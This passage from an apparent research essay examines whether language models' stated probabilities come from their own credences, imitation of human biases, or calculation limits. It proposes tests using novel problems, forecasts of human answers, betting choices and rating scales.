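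A new scale can also make the task harder. In Jhang's tests, smaller scales sharply reduced the share of answers that repeated a number from the prompt, but increased errors. Experimenters should therefore include problems with known answers on every scale. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than on the usual scale. Each step is worth five percentage points, which fits the models' habit of answering in multiples of five.

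### Events that nobody has published

A model may repeat the results of an experiment described in its training data. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reran a published study in which participants learn that one of two people at a hospital, a man and a woman, is a doctor, and then that the man or the woman performed surgery. The design compares a model's final probabilities with those implied by its own earlier answers, which is a good test of coherence. But if the answers resemble the human ones, it could be because the model was trained on text about the original study.

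New problems rule out that explanation. Jhang wrote new character sketches in the style of Kahneman and Tversky, such as one of a keen birdwatcher who may or may not drive a truck for a living. The models showed no confirmed tendency to rate two things together as more likely than the less likely of the two alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its high reasoning setting, leaned toward rating the combination as less likely, as the rules of probability require.

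Jhang also tested for hindsight bias. People who learn how a story ended overestimate the probability they would have given that ending beforehand. Four model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the ending a lower probability after learning it and being told to set it aside. They may have overcorrected in response to the instruction. Removing the instruction raised the probabilities in two of the three cases that Jhang formally tested.

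Weaker models show a human bias on new data. Bini and colleagues showed models charts of newly simulated random series and asked for forecasts. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash expected each series to stay near its recent values for longer than it did. Their larger counterparts were close to correct one step ahead but made the same error five steps ahead. The models couldn't have memorized these series, so the bias came from something more general than recall, perhaps a rule of thumb learned from people or one that any forecaster with limited ability would adopt.

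New events can test whether a model's answers come from memory of experiments, but not whether they imitate a general human style. A model trained on thousands of human estimates could produce a human-looking probability for an event that nobody has considered.

### Forecasting the human answer

An experimenter can test whether a model generally imitates human answers by asking for its own probability on a problem, then asking in a fresh context what the average person would answer. If the model is imitating people, its errors should follow its forecast of human answers, even when that forecast is wrong. This comparison is better than one with published human data because a model can only imitate people as it represents them.

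Suppose the correct answer is 8%, the model predicts that people will say 75%, and its own answer is 28%. That answer is 20 points above the correct one, or 30% of the 67-point distance to the predicted human answer. One problem can't show that imitation caused this, because a calculation error could also give 28%. The experimenter needs many problems, some where the model predicts that people will answer too high and others where it predicts they will answer too low. If the model imitates people, its errors should go toward its forecast of their answers on every problem. Under the Bayesian Sampler, they should go toward one half, whatever the forecast. The two accounts predict the same direction whenever people lean toward one half, so the most useful problems are those where the predicted directions differ, such as when the correct answer is 30% and the predicted human answer is 10%.

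Telling a model to answer as a person is a weaker version of this test. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors, the share of rational answers to preference questions fell by 3.9 percentage points, but answers to belief questions didn't change significantly. So the models weren't simply taking on the prompted character when they answered belief questions.

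### Does the bias reach the choices?

A bias that affects only the wording of a report should disappear when the model chooses between bets. For example, the experimenter can offer the model that reported 28% a choice between a bet that pays £10 if the patient is ill and a lottery with an 18% chance of £10. The model should take the bet if its credence is 28% and the lottery if its credence is 8%. The same method works for rounding. If a model reports 70% for several events, price lists with rows one point apart can show whether it switches at 68% for one and 72% for another.

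A model's choices can also be imitations, since people's bets reflect their mistakes too. If the choices show the same bias as the stated probabilities, the bias isn't confined to the reports, but its source is still unknown. If they don't, the bias is in how the model reports probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models' stated probabilities predict most of what can be predicted about their decisions, so those reports can't be mere habits of phrasing.

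### How much of each

A model that gives round numbers is better described as rounding a credence the way people do than as merely imitating human answers. Round numbers are still the strongest evidence for imitation, because they persist even on scales where they have no special meaning. But a model with a credence of 0.72 could write "70%" and still prefer a bet on the event to a lottery with a 71% chance of the same prize.

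For base rates and sums, limited calculation explains more of the evidence than copying does. The errors depend on whether the numbers appear in a table or a story, and they shrink when models reason or run code. Reasoning might also help a model recognize a textbook problem, but that wouldn't explain its success with Filbry and colleagues' invented proteins. If longer reasoning amounts to drawing more cases, the Bayesian Sampler doesn't fit well either. In Potash's tests, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and still had lasting mismatches.

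The answers of older models that responded immediately, such as those Zhu and Griffiths tested, may reflect the model's own credence, imitation of the usual human answer, or both. A model can form a rough credence from the evidence and rely on the usual human answer where the evidence runs out. The forecast test can measure how much each contributes only if the experimenter varies the amount of evidence in the prompt. If the model's report moves closer to its forecast of human answers as the experimenter removes evidence, the model is imitating people to make up for the missing evidence.
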